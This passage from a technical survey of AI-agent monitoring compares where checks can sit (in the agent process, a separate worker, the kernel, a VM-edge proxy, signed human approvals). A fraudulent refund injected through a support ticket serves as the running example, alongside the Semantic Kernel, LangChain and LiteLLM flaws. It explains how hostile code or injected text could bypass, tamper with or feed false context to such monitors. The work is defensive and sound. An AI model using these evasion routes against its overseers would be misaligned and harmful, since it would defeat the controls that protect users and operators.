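The lost checks described so far were all accidents. Anderson's first requirement, that nobody can tamper with the monitor, concerns code written to defeat it. ScopeGate and FORGE don't claim to meet this requirement against hostile code in the agent process. People disagree about how much that matters because they disagree about how likely such code is to run there.

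### What hostile code could change

Ordinary Python and JavaScript let code in one part of a program change almost any other part. The program finds most functions by name while it runs, and any library can make a name refer to a different function. In the refund agent, hostile code could replace the policy check with a function that always returns "allow". It could also raise the limit in the policy from 200 to 2,000, or edit the order record so that the stranger's account looks correct. Or it could wait until the check approves 190 euros and then change the amount.

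A developer can make some ways of defeating the check harder, but in ordinary Python the usual precautions mostly prevent accidents rather than deliberate tampering. For example, Python doesn't stop other code in the process from changing ScopeGate's supposedly fixed policy. FORGE's policy engine runs separately, but its wrappers are in the agent process. If hostile code removes a wrapper, the engine never receives the request.

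Hostile code would rarely need to tamper with the check while the payment key is in the agent's process, because it could use the key to pay the stranger directly. Tampering becomes worthwhile once the key is elsewhere and the program that holds it relies on a verdict from the agent's process. A shop therefore gains little by hardening the check while the key is in the same process.

### Whom each system guards against

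The table compares the threat models that Mellafe Zuvic, Palumbo and colleagues, Khan, Joos and Pradel, and Hempel and colleagues set out for their systems.

| System | What the attacker controls | What must stay trustworthy | Hostile code in the agent process |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScopeGate | Text the model reads, or the model's weights | Framework, tools, policy | Excluded |
| FORGE | Models and outside content, including one agent used against another | Wrappers, provenance records, monitor, policy | Excluded |
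| SoundGate | Nothing: an honest operator relies on a framework's pause or cancel | Tools and their wrappers | Excluded |
| AgentBouncer | Text, tools, scripts, code repositories and their dependencies | Agent framework, kernel, system programs, model provider, user | Covered only in tools that run apart from the framework |
| Kairos | Text the agent reads, with full knowledge of the policy; for confinement, the whole agent | Host, virtual machine, monitor, operator | Covered for confinement |

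Several apparent disagreements come from assuming different attackers. Mellafe Zuvic says a check can sit inside the application, which is right when the attacker controls only text and so can't make a call skip the check. An attacker who controls code can skip it, so Hempel and colleagues are right to want the monitor outside the agent's reach in that case.

FORGE can sound like Kairos partly because the papers define "agent" differently. Palumbo and colleagues describe FORGE's enforcement layer as entirely outside the agent, by which they mean the component that the model drives. Hempel and colleagues also count that component's tools, its memory and every process it starts, so FORGE's wrappers are inside the agent by their definition.

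Khan lists compromised tools as out of scope, so the paper does not claim that SoundGate's separate process defends against tampering. Khan also leaves the operator to ensure that an approval came from a person. If the shop stored the secret for submitting approvals in the agent process, hostile code there could approve its own refund.

Kairos claims the broadest guarantee, but against hostile code it ensures only confinement. This means that every effect must pass through the monitor, though the monitor may still make the wrong decision.

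Microsoft's toolkit is harder to classify. Microsoft lists changes to policies, logs and software packages "in transit or at rest" as tampering, which leaves out changes to a policy already loaded into memory. It also lists tools that lead to code execution as a threat, and assigns the handling of that threat to a separate runtime component with sandboxes.

The in-process designs assume an attacker who controls text but not code. That assumption can fail in three obvious ways: a tool runs code the model wrote, the framework has a flaw, or a package is malicious.

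### When text becomes code

A tool that runs model-written code in the agent process breaks the assumption by design. The calculator that uses `eval` is one example, and the escapes from smolagents' interpreter show that a barrier around such code can fail. It is unclear how many deployed agents have such a tool. A developer can at least see that the tool is there, but it is harder to notice that an ordinary tool runs code.

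Microsoft (2026) described two flaws of this kind in Semantic Kernel, its open-source agent framework. In one demonstration, an agent had a hotel search tool that took one argument, the city. The framework inserted the city into a short Python expression and evaluated the expression to filter the results, so a specially written city value could contain code that the framework would run.

Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated this and checked each expression against a list of forbidden names. Microsoft's researchers got around the list and started a program on the agent's machine with a single prompt. They call such lists fragile in Python because the language offers many other ways to perform a forbidden operation. The repaired version relies mostly on a list of safe constructs and functions and refuses anything else. The flaw affected only agents that ran a version of the Python package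 before 1.39.4 and whose search tool used the framework's in-memory store with its default filter.

The other flaw was in the .NET version. Semantic Kernel could run model-written code in an isolated cloud sandbox, with helper functions on the agent's machine (the host) to carry files in and out. It mistakenly registered the download helper as a tool, which let the model choose where to save the file. Without breaking the sandbox, the researchers had an agent write a script inside it and then save the script on the host in a place from which the operating system would later run it. A similar flaw in the upload helper let an injected prompt send files such as login keys from the host into the sandbox.

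Microsoft fixed both flaws before publishing, and its account describes demonstrations by its own researchers, not attacks on deployed agents.

Each of these attacks began with a tool call that an in-process check at the dispatch point could have refused. ScopeGate denies any tool missing from the policy, and an operator probably wouldn't have listed a file helper that nobody meant to expose. The attack through the hotel search is harder to stop, because the operator would have listed that tool, and only a rule restricting the city to known names would have caught the hostile value. Few people would think to write such a rule for a tool that only reads data.

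Once the code in the "city" started, a dispatch check could no longer control it. A kernel rule against starting other programs would have stopped the demonstration, but code inside the process can send a refund without starting one. If a separate worker had held the payment key, the code could only have sent the worker a request, which the worker would have checked against the order.

### A LangChain flaw that needed no tool call

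In December 2025, Cyata (2025), a company that sells security and governance tools for agents, published a flaw in LangChain's core library. It concerned serialization, which turns a program's objects into text for storage and later turns the text back into objects. LangChain puts a reserved marker on text that represents one of its own objects. The functions that write this text failed to neutralise the marker when it occurred in ordinary data. An attack would go like this:

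1. Injected text leads the model to include the marker in one of the extra data fields attached to its reply.

2. LangChain saves the reply as part of some routine job, such as streaming events or storing the message history. The official advisory lists 12 vulnerable paths.

3. When LangChain loads the data again, it takes the marked field for one of its own objects and builds that object.

4. While building it, LangChain can fill in a secret from the application's environment variables. Until the fix, it did this by default.

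LangChain builds only objects from an approved list. Cyata found an object on that list that sends a web request as soon as it is created. The attacker can choose the address, and the request could carry the secret. If the shop kept its payment key in an environment variable, an attacker could steal the key through a ticket without the model proposing a refund.

Cyata did not establish that the flaw alone could run arbitrary code. Another approved object contains a text template that can run Python, but only if the application later renders it. Cyata suspected there was a more direct path but had not confirmed one. OSV's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity and says it allows secrets to be extracted. LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. Cyata reports no attack on a real application.

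This may be the most instructive of the framework flaws for deciding where to put a monitor. The attacker controls only text, as Mellafe Zuvic assumes, but a check on tool calls has nothing to examine. A proxy that allowed connections only to the payment service and the model provider would have blocked the request to the attacker's address, but not the simpler leak that Cyata also describes, in which the secret ends up in the message history and the agent repeats it to the attacker. Moving the payment key to another process protects it from both attacks, although any secrets left in the agent's environment are still exposed.

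### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives applications one interface to models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, where most Python developers get their libraries. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the breach to Trivy, a security scanner in the project's release process, through which the attackers apparently obtained publishing credentials.

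The malware looked for environment variables, cloud and SSH keys, and database passwords, and sent what it found to the attackers' server. One of the two versions also included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for a program that never uses LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains how the company discovered the malware. A plugin in the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency, and a bug made the malware launch copies of itself until the machine crashed. LiteLLM's developers warn that agent frameworks could have installed LiteLLM in the same way.

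PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts over 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes before PyPI quarantined the malicious versions. LiteLLM puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's duration fits the download count better, because LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute would produce only 68,000 in 40 minutes. The number of affected applications is unknown, since one build system can download a package many times.

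None of the three accounts describes malware altering an agent's tool check. The malware did not need to, because it could take the keys and use them elsewhere.

The incident is a hard test for every placement of a monitor because the start-up file runs before the application's first line, and so before the application can attach a hook, install FORGE's wrappers or give up any rights through Landlock. Whatever launches Python would have to impose the restrictions. Joos and Pradel trust the agent framework, so malware among its dependencies falls outside AgentBouncer's threat model.

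Kairos would do better because the stolen data would have to pass through its proxy. The malware encrypted the data first, so Kairos would not be able to detect a payment key in the request. But Kairos should still hold the request, because no trusted source would have supplied the attackers' address. The outcome would then depend on the oracle.

Moving the payment key to a worker helps only if the worker is also separate from the agent in other ways. If it starts from the same Python installation as the agent, the malicious file runs there too and finds the key, so the shop should give the worker its own short list of packages. Access tokens are another risk on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. FutureSearch found that the malware used any token it could find there to read every secret in the cluster, and tried to start a privileged container on each machine.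 A worker in a separate container would be safe from this only if the agent's token didn't allow either action.

Some protections against this kind of attack take less work than a monitor. PyPI recommends a lock file, which fixes the exact version and checksum of every package. It estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installs fetched the latest version. LiteLLM's official container image had fixed its versions and was unaffected. PyPI also suggests refusing any release less than, say, three days old. The malicious versions were available for far less time than that. A strict delay would also hold back urgent fixes such as LangChain's, so PyPI advises exempting security updates.

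### The case for a check that code could defeat

Defenders of in-process checks can accept all of this and still recommend them. They would argue that most deployed tools are fixed functions that a developer wrote and reviewed, and that a support agent doesn't need to run code from the model. An attacker who gets code running in an ordinary web application can steal its keys too, but companies respond by patching the application rather than dismissing its permission checks as worthless.

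The difference in effort between the attacks supports them. Anyone can write a fraudulent ticket, and ScopeGate stopped every unauthorised payout in Mellafe Zuvic's payment test. The Semantic Kernel and LangChain flaws required particular versions and features, and the LiteLLM malware reached only those who installed it within a few hours. These cases don't give a rate for either kind of attack, but they are a good reason to block the easy kind even if the check would fail against the hard kind. A check also catches honest mistakes, as FORGE did in the airline tests.

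The argument from reviewed tools is weaker. Most tools may be fixed functions, though that is an impression rather than a count. More importantly, a developer who reviews a tool reads the tool's own code, so a shop's review of `issue_refund` would have missed both the hotel search flaw and the LangChain flaw. The hotel search was a fixed function with one argument, and its flaw was in the framework's default filter. LangChain's flaw lasted two and a half years in a library that, as Cyata points out, many people had examined.

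An in-process check's log is also unreliable after an attack, because hostile code could have written to it. Microsoft's governance toolkit links its log entries with hashes, which reveal a later change to an entry but not an entry that was false when hostile code wrote it. The shop would do better to compare its orders with the payment service's list of refunds. For operators who ran a vulnerable version of Semantic Kernel, Microsoft recommends searching the host's records for unexpected programs and outgoing connections, and replacing any credentials the agent could reach.

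## Can a monitor outside the process know enough to decide?

A monitor outside the agent process is harder to tamper with, but it may have little information on which to base a decision. The ticket and the earlier messages are inside the process, and a payment request contains neither. Supporters of framework checks therefore want to make the decision inside the process, where that information is. Critics reply that the information doesn't help if hostile code can switch the check off.

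Hempel and colleagues, whose monitor Kairos works at the edge of a virtual machine, acknowledge the loss and call it a semantic gap. A policy about tools can attach a rule to an operation and to the role of each argument, but a Kairos policy can refer only to a path or destination and the values being sent. Hempel and colleagues regard checks on tool calls and checks at the boundary as complementary.

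### The 950-euro refund at each placement

Besides its limits on the amount and the account, the shop might want a rule about untrusted influence, such as never paying an account that came from a ticket's text. The table shows which placements can enforce each rule.

| Placement | What it receives | 200-euro limit | Account on the order | Untrusted influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch point | Tool name, arguments, conversation | Yes | Yes, after looking up the order | Approximately |
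| Woven HTTP check | Address and request body | Yes, if it can read the payment service's format | Yes, after looking up the order | Only with a recorded link to the model's messages |
| Kernel | IP address, port, encrypted bytes | No | No | No |
| Separate worker | Arguments and any context sent to it | Yes | Yes, after looking up the order | Only if that context is reliable |
| Payment service | Account, amount, key | Yes, if it stores a ceiling | Only with its own record of the original payment | No |

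A monitor in the kernel has the least information. Joos and Pradel point out that installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both appear as a connection to some address on port 443. A 950-euro refund looks much like a 190-euro refund to the kernel. The decrypting proxies in AgentBouncer and Kairos recover a request's address and body but not its link to a model's message.

Even a monitor at the dispatch point can't trace exactly what influenced a call. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes one that searches a call's arguments for protected information from the agent's context. It also detects derived values that the operator registered in advance, but not arbitrary paraphrases or the results of unregistered computations.

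A separate worker can still enforce both of the shop's limits, because it can compare the request with the shop's own records. The influence rule is harder to move, but the shop loses little without it if the worker always takes the account from the order. A customer could still falsely report a broken parcel and get 190 euros back, but an influence rule couldn't stop that without also blocking honest refunds.

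Open-ended tools make an agent's actions harder to judge from outside the process. Joos and Pradel give the example of an agent that adds a line to the file a user's shell runs at start-up. The edit is correct if the user asked for a change to the shell's search path and suspicious if the user asked for an update to a README, but the system call is the same in both cases.

A check inside the process can have this problem too. *Tether* (2026) includes a rule against uploading a file copied from any server on a list, unless the agent has rewritten the file since. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, the rule can refer to the file paths. If it has only a general shell tool, each event is a string of commands, and the rule can only approximate the same intent. How much a check can determine about an action therefore depends on the tool's design as well as the check's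 location.

### Context supplied by the untrusted process

An outside monitor that needs the conversation usually has to get it from the agent process. Under the Agent Control Specification, the policy receives the agent's history, including any approvals, only through a snapshot that the application assembles. The right decision can depend on that history, as in Microsoft's example of a Slack token that is fine for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

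If the shop moved the policy engine to another machine but still let the agent process assemble the snapshot, hostile code in that process could leave out the ticket or add a manager's approval that never happened. The engine would then apply the policy correctly to false facts.

AgentBouncer similarly depends on the agent loop. The kernel reports what a tool is trying to do, but the loop supplies the task, the tool call and the model's stated reason for it, and Joos and Pradel assume that the loop is honest.

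Code can also mislabel context without being malicious. In Agenra, the policy language with a verified core, the application classifies the sources. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues warn that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text an attacker wrote. In the shop, that text could be a delivery note the customer typed into the order form.

Kairos matches values at the boundary instead of getting their provenance from the agent process, and Hempel and colleagues state that such a monitor can only approximate provenance. Missing a match holds up a legitimate refund if the value is a trusted account number, and may release a customer's private data if the value is part of that data.

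A match can also mislead, because it shows only that the value appeared somewhere in a trusted source. Suppose the ticket leads the agent to look up an accomplice's order. The accomplice's account is then on the list of trusted values, and Kairos's provenance test could accept it as the recipient.

In the AgentDojo tests without attacks, Kairos's policy released 83% of effects by itself, and the decision oracle refused only one of the rest. Under attack, the policy released 72% by itself. The tests didn't run at the real boundary, so these figures don't measure the semantic gap. Hempel and colleagues say measuring it would require a benchmark whose actions produce real system effects.

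Some rules about influence don't require tracing values at all. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor that keeps a set $C$ of the tools an agent may use. Trusted input can add tools to the set, and reading anything untrusted removes a fixed set $R$:

$$C \leftarrow C \setminus R$$

An outside monitor could apply this rule if the agent's untrusted reads also passed through it. The rule would suit an agent that should never make payments after reading a web page. For the refund agent, it would block every refund that follows a ticket, or block no refunds at all if $R$ left out `issue_refund`.

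### Context from outside the process

A monitor could also read the traffic between the agent process and the model provider. An application normally sends the conversation with each request to the model, so this traffic contains the ticket and the model's proposed refund. Kairos's proxy already reads this traffic, and so does AgentSight, which *guardscope* (2026) lists among the tools that observe agents from outside their process.

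With a proxy on both connections, the shop could refuse any payment the model had not proposed. This would catch a library that used the payment key on its own, but it would also stop the nightly refund job unless the shop made an exception. The check would not stop the fraudulent refund, because the model proposed it. Hostile code could also get around the check by sending the model an invented conversation that leads it to propose a payment.

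According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic already signs Claude's thinking blocks, and Google's signatures on Gemini 3 responses also cover function calls. When an application sends signed output back, the provider can confirm that its model produced it. *Beyond Training* distinguishes this check from provenance that a third party can verify, so the signatures wouldn't help the shop's worker. Even a signature that the worker could verify would prove only that the model generated the request to send the stranger 950 euros.

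Context is safer when it is collected before the agent process can change it. The signed user messages in Kodathala's design let the gateway block identity-spoofing attempts that a policy on actions alone missed. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a paper on browser agents, puts the check in the server that receives the agent's request. One version extracts the permitted values from the user's task before the agent starts. Similarly, the shop's ticket system could send the identity of the logged-in customer directly to the worker, which could then reject refunds on anyone else's orders.

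This approach fails when a necessary value appears only in untrusted material. If the user asks a browser agent to complete whatever set-up steps a web page describes, the request contains no permitted address, so the server rejects the page's address whether it is hostile or legitimate.

### Approvals that the agent process can't forge

Context can pass safely through the agent process if a trusted party has signed it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies this idea to human approval. In a survey the paper cites, 15 of 21 production agent systems use human approval in some form. The paper's approach is modeled on a European payment rule that ties a payer's authentication code to the amount and payee shown on the screen, so that changing either one invalidates the code.

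They built a gateway called Agent Step-Up, which runs on a separate host. If the shop required a manager's approval for refunds over 200 euros, it would handle the fraudulent one like this:

1. The gateway converts the proposed call into a description $\Delta$ containing the order, the account and the amount. The agent's explanation is not part of $\Delta$.

2. It computes a short code, $h = \text{SHA-256}(\text{JCS}(\Delta))$. JCS is a standard way of writing structured data so that the same content always produces the same bytes.

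3. It generates an approval card from $\Delta$ and shows it on the manager's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.

4. If the manager approves, a passkey on the phone signs a challenge that commits to $h$. A passkey is a cryptographic key that the phone can use without revealing it to the agent.

5. The gateway carries out the stored $\Delta$, and only once.

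The card would show 950 euros and the stranger's account, no matter how the agent had described the refund. The manager would still have to notice that the account was wrong. That would be easier if the gateway looked up the order and showed the correct account beside it. The phone's authenticator doesn't display what it signs, so the manager would also have to trust the page that shows the card.

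Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten agent runtimes. Based on their reading of the programming interfaces, none produced an approval record that a third party could verify. They could test how firmly an approval was tied to an action in eight of the runtimes, and in four of those the action could change after approval. A worker that accepts such a runtime's report that an action was approved is relying on one more piece of unverified information from the agent process.

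In another test, 15 language models acting as approvers caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description and 98% when they read the gateway's card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test material. No people took part, so the results don't show how often a manager would spot a bad refund. A simulated human approver gave in to repeated requests in 45 to 60% of trials, and a second device had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's own host.

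SoundGate gives the approver less information, because a label such as `refund:4711` contains neither the amount nor the account. The manager has to get those from somewhere else, and if they come from the agent process, hostile code can falsify them. Khan excludes the quality of the human decision from SoundGate's goals, but did test a timer that rejects a held effect if nobody answers in time. A late approval could not revive the rejected effect.

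A person can also sign a general permission in advance, which *Agent Authenticator* (2026) calls a mandate. The mandate lists what an agent may do, which actions need fresh approval, and when the permission expires. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) describes similar mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol, which let an agent pay without the user being present.

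*Provable Authority* (2026) combines standing and one-time permission. In its example, an agent can pay a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor, but a $50,000 payment to a new vendor needs a person's approval. That approval covers one payment and doesn't raise the agent's usual limits. The receiving program also has to reject reused approvals, so *ZeroGate* (2026) compares each signed approval with the outgoing request and records its use before sending anything.

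For the shop, the most useful signature might come from the order system. It could sign a mandate for order 4711 that contained the account on file and the 200-euro limit. If the payment service accepted such mandates, it could enforce both restrictions without access to the shop's database, and hostile code in the agent process couldn't change either. The service would have to track refunds made under each mandate, or the agent could use the same one repeatedly.

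### What each decision costs

The figures below come from different tests, and each covers a different part of the work.

| System | Where the check sits | What the figure covers | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | In the application | Policy evaluation alone | Under 0.1 ms in at least 99% of cases |
| FORGE | Wrappers in the process, separate policy engine | One decision with 32 agents running | Median 0.19 ms at the monitor, 0.72 ms in the agent's code |
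| Open Agent Passport | Framework hook | One authorization | Median 53 ms |
| SoundGate | Separate process | One write, approved immediately if held | Median 1.1 ms |
| Kairos | Edge of a virtual machine | Mediation without the oracle | About 1.9 ms per file operation, 1.15 ms per web request |
| AgentBouncer | System calls | One decision by a language model | 3.3 s |

Placement explains little of the variation in speed. The slowest fixed-rule check is the Open Agent Passport, a framework hook. It may be slow because it keeps its policies in a cloud registry, as Kodathala describes. Capacity is unlikely to be a problem for a shop either. Palumbo and colleagues measured about 24,000 decisions a second when they replayed recorded requests through FORGE, and Khan measured about 12,000 a second for SoundGate with its decisions saved to disk.

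The large overheads arise when fixed rules can't settle a case and a language model has to. AgentBouncer's model makes fewer than eight decisions per task, but they take about 25 of the 47 seconds that AgentBouncer adds. Designs inside the process can also add a lot of overhead. CaMeL uses about 2.8 times the usual input tokens, according to a figure cited by Hempel and colleagues.

A worker can compare a refund with the order without calling a model, so its check should take milliseconds plus the time for a database lookup. If the shop sends larger refunds to a manager, the customers who requested them will wait until the manager answers.
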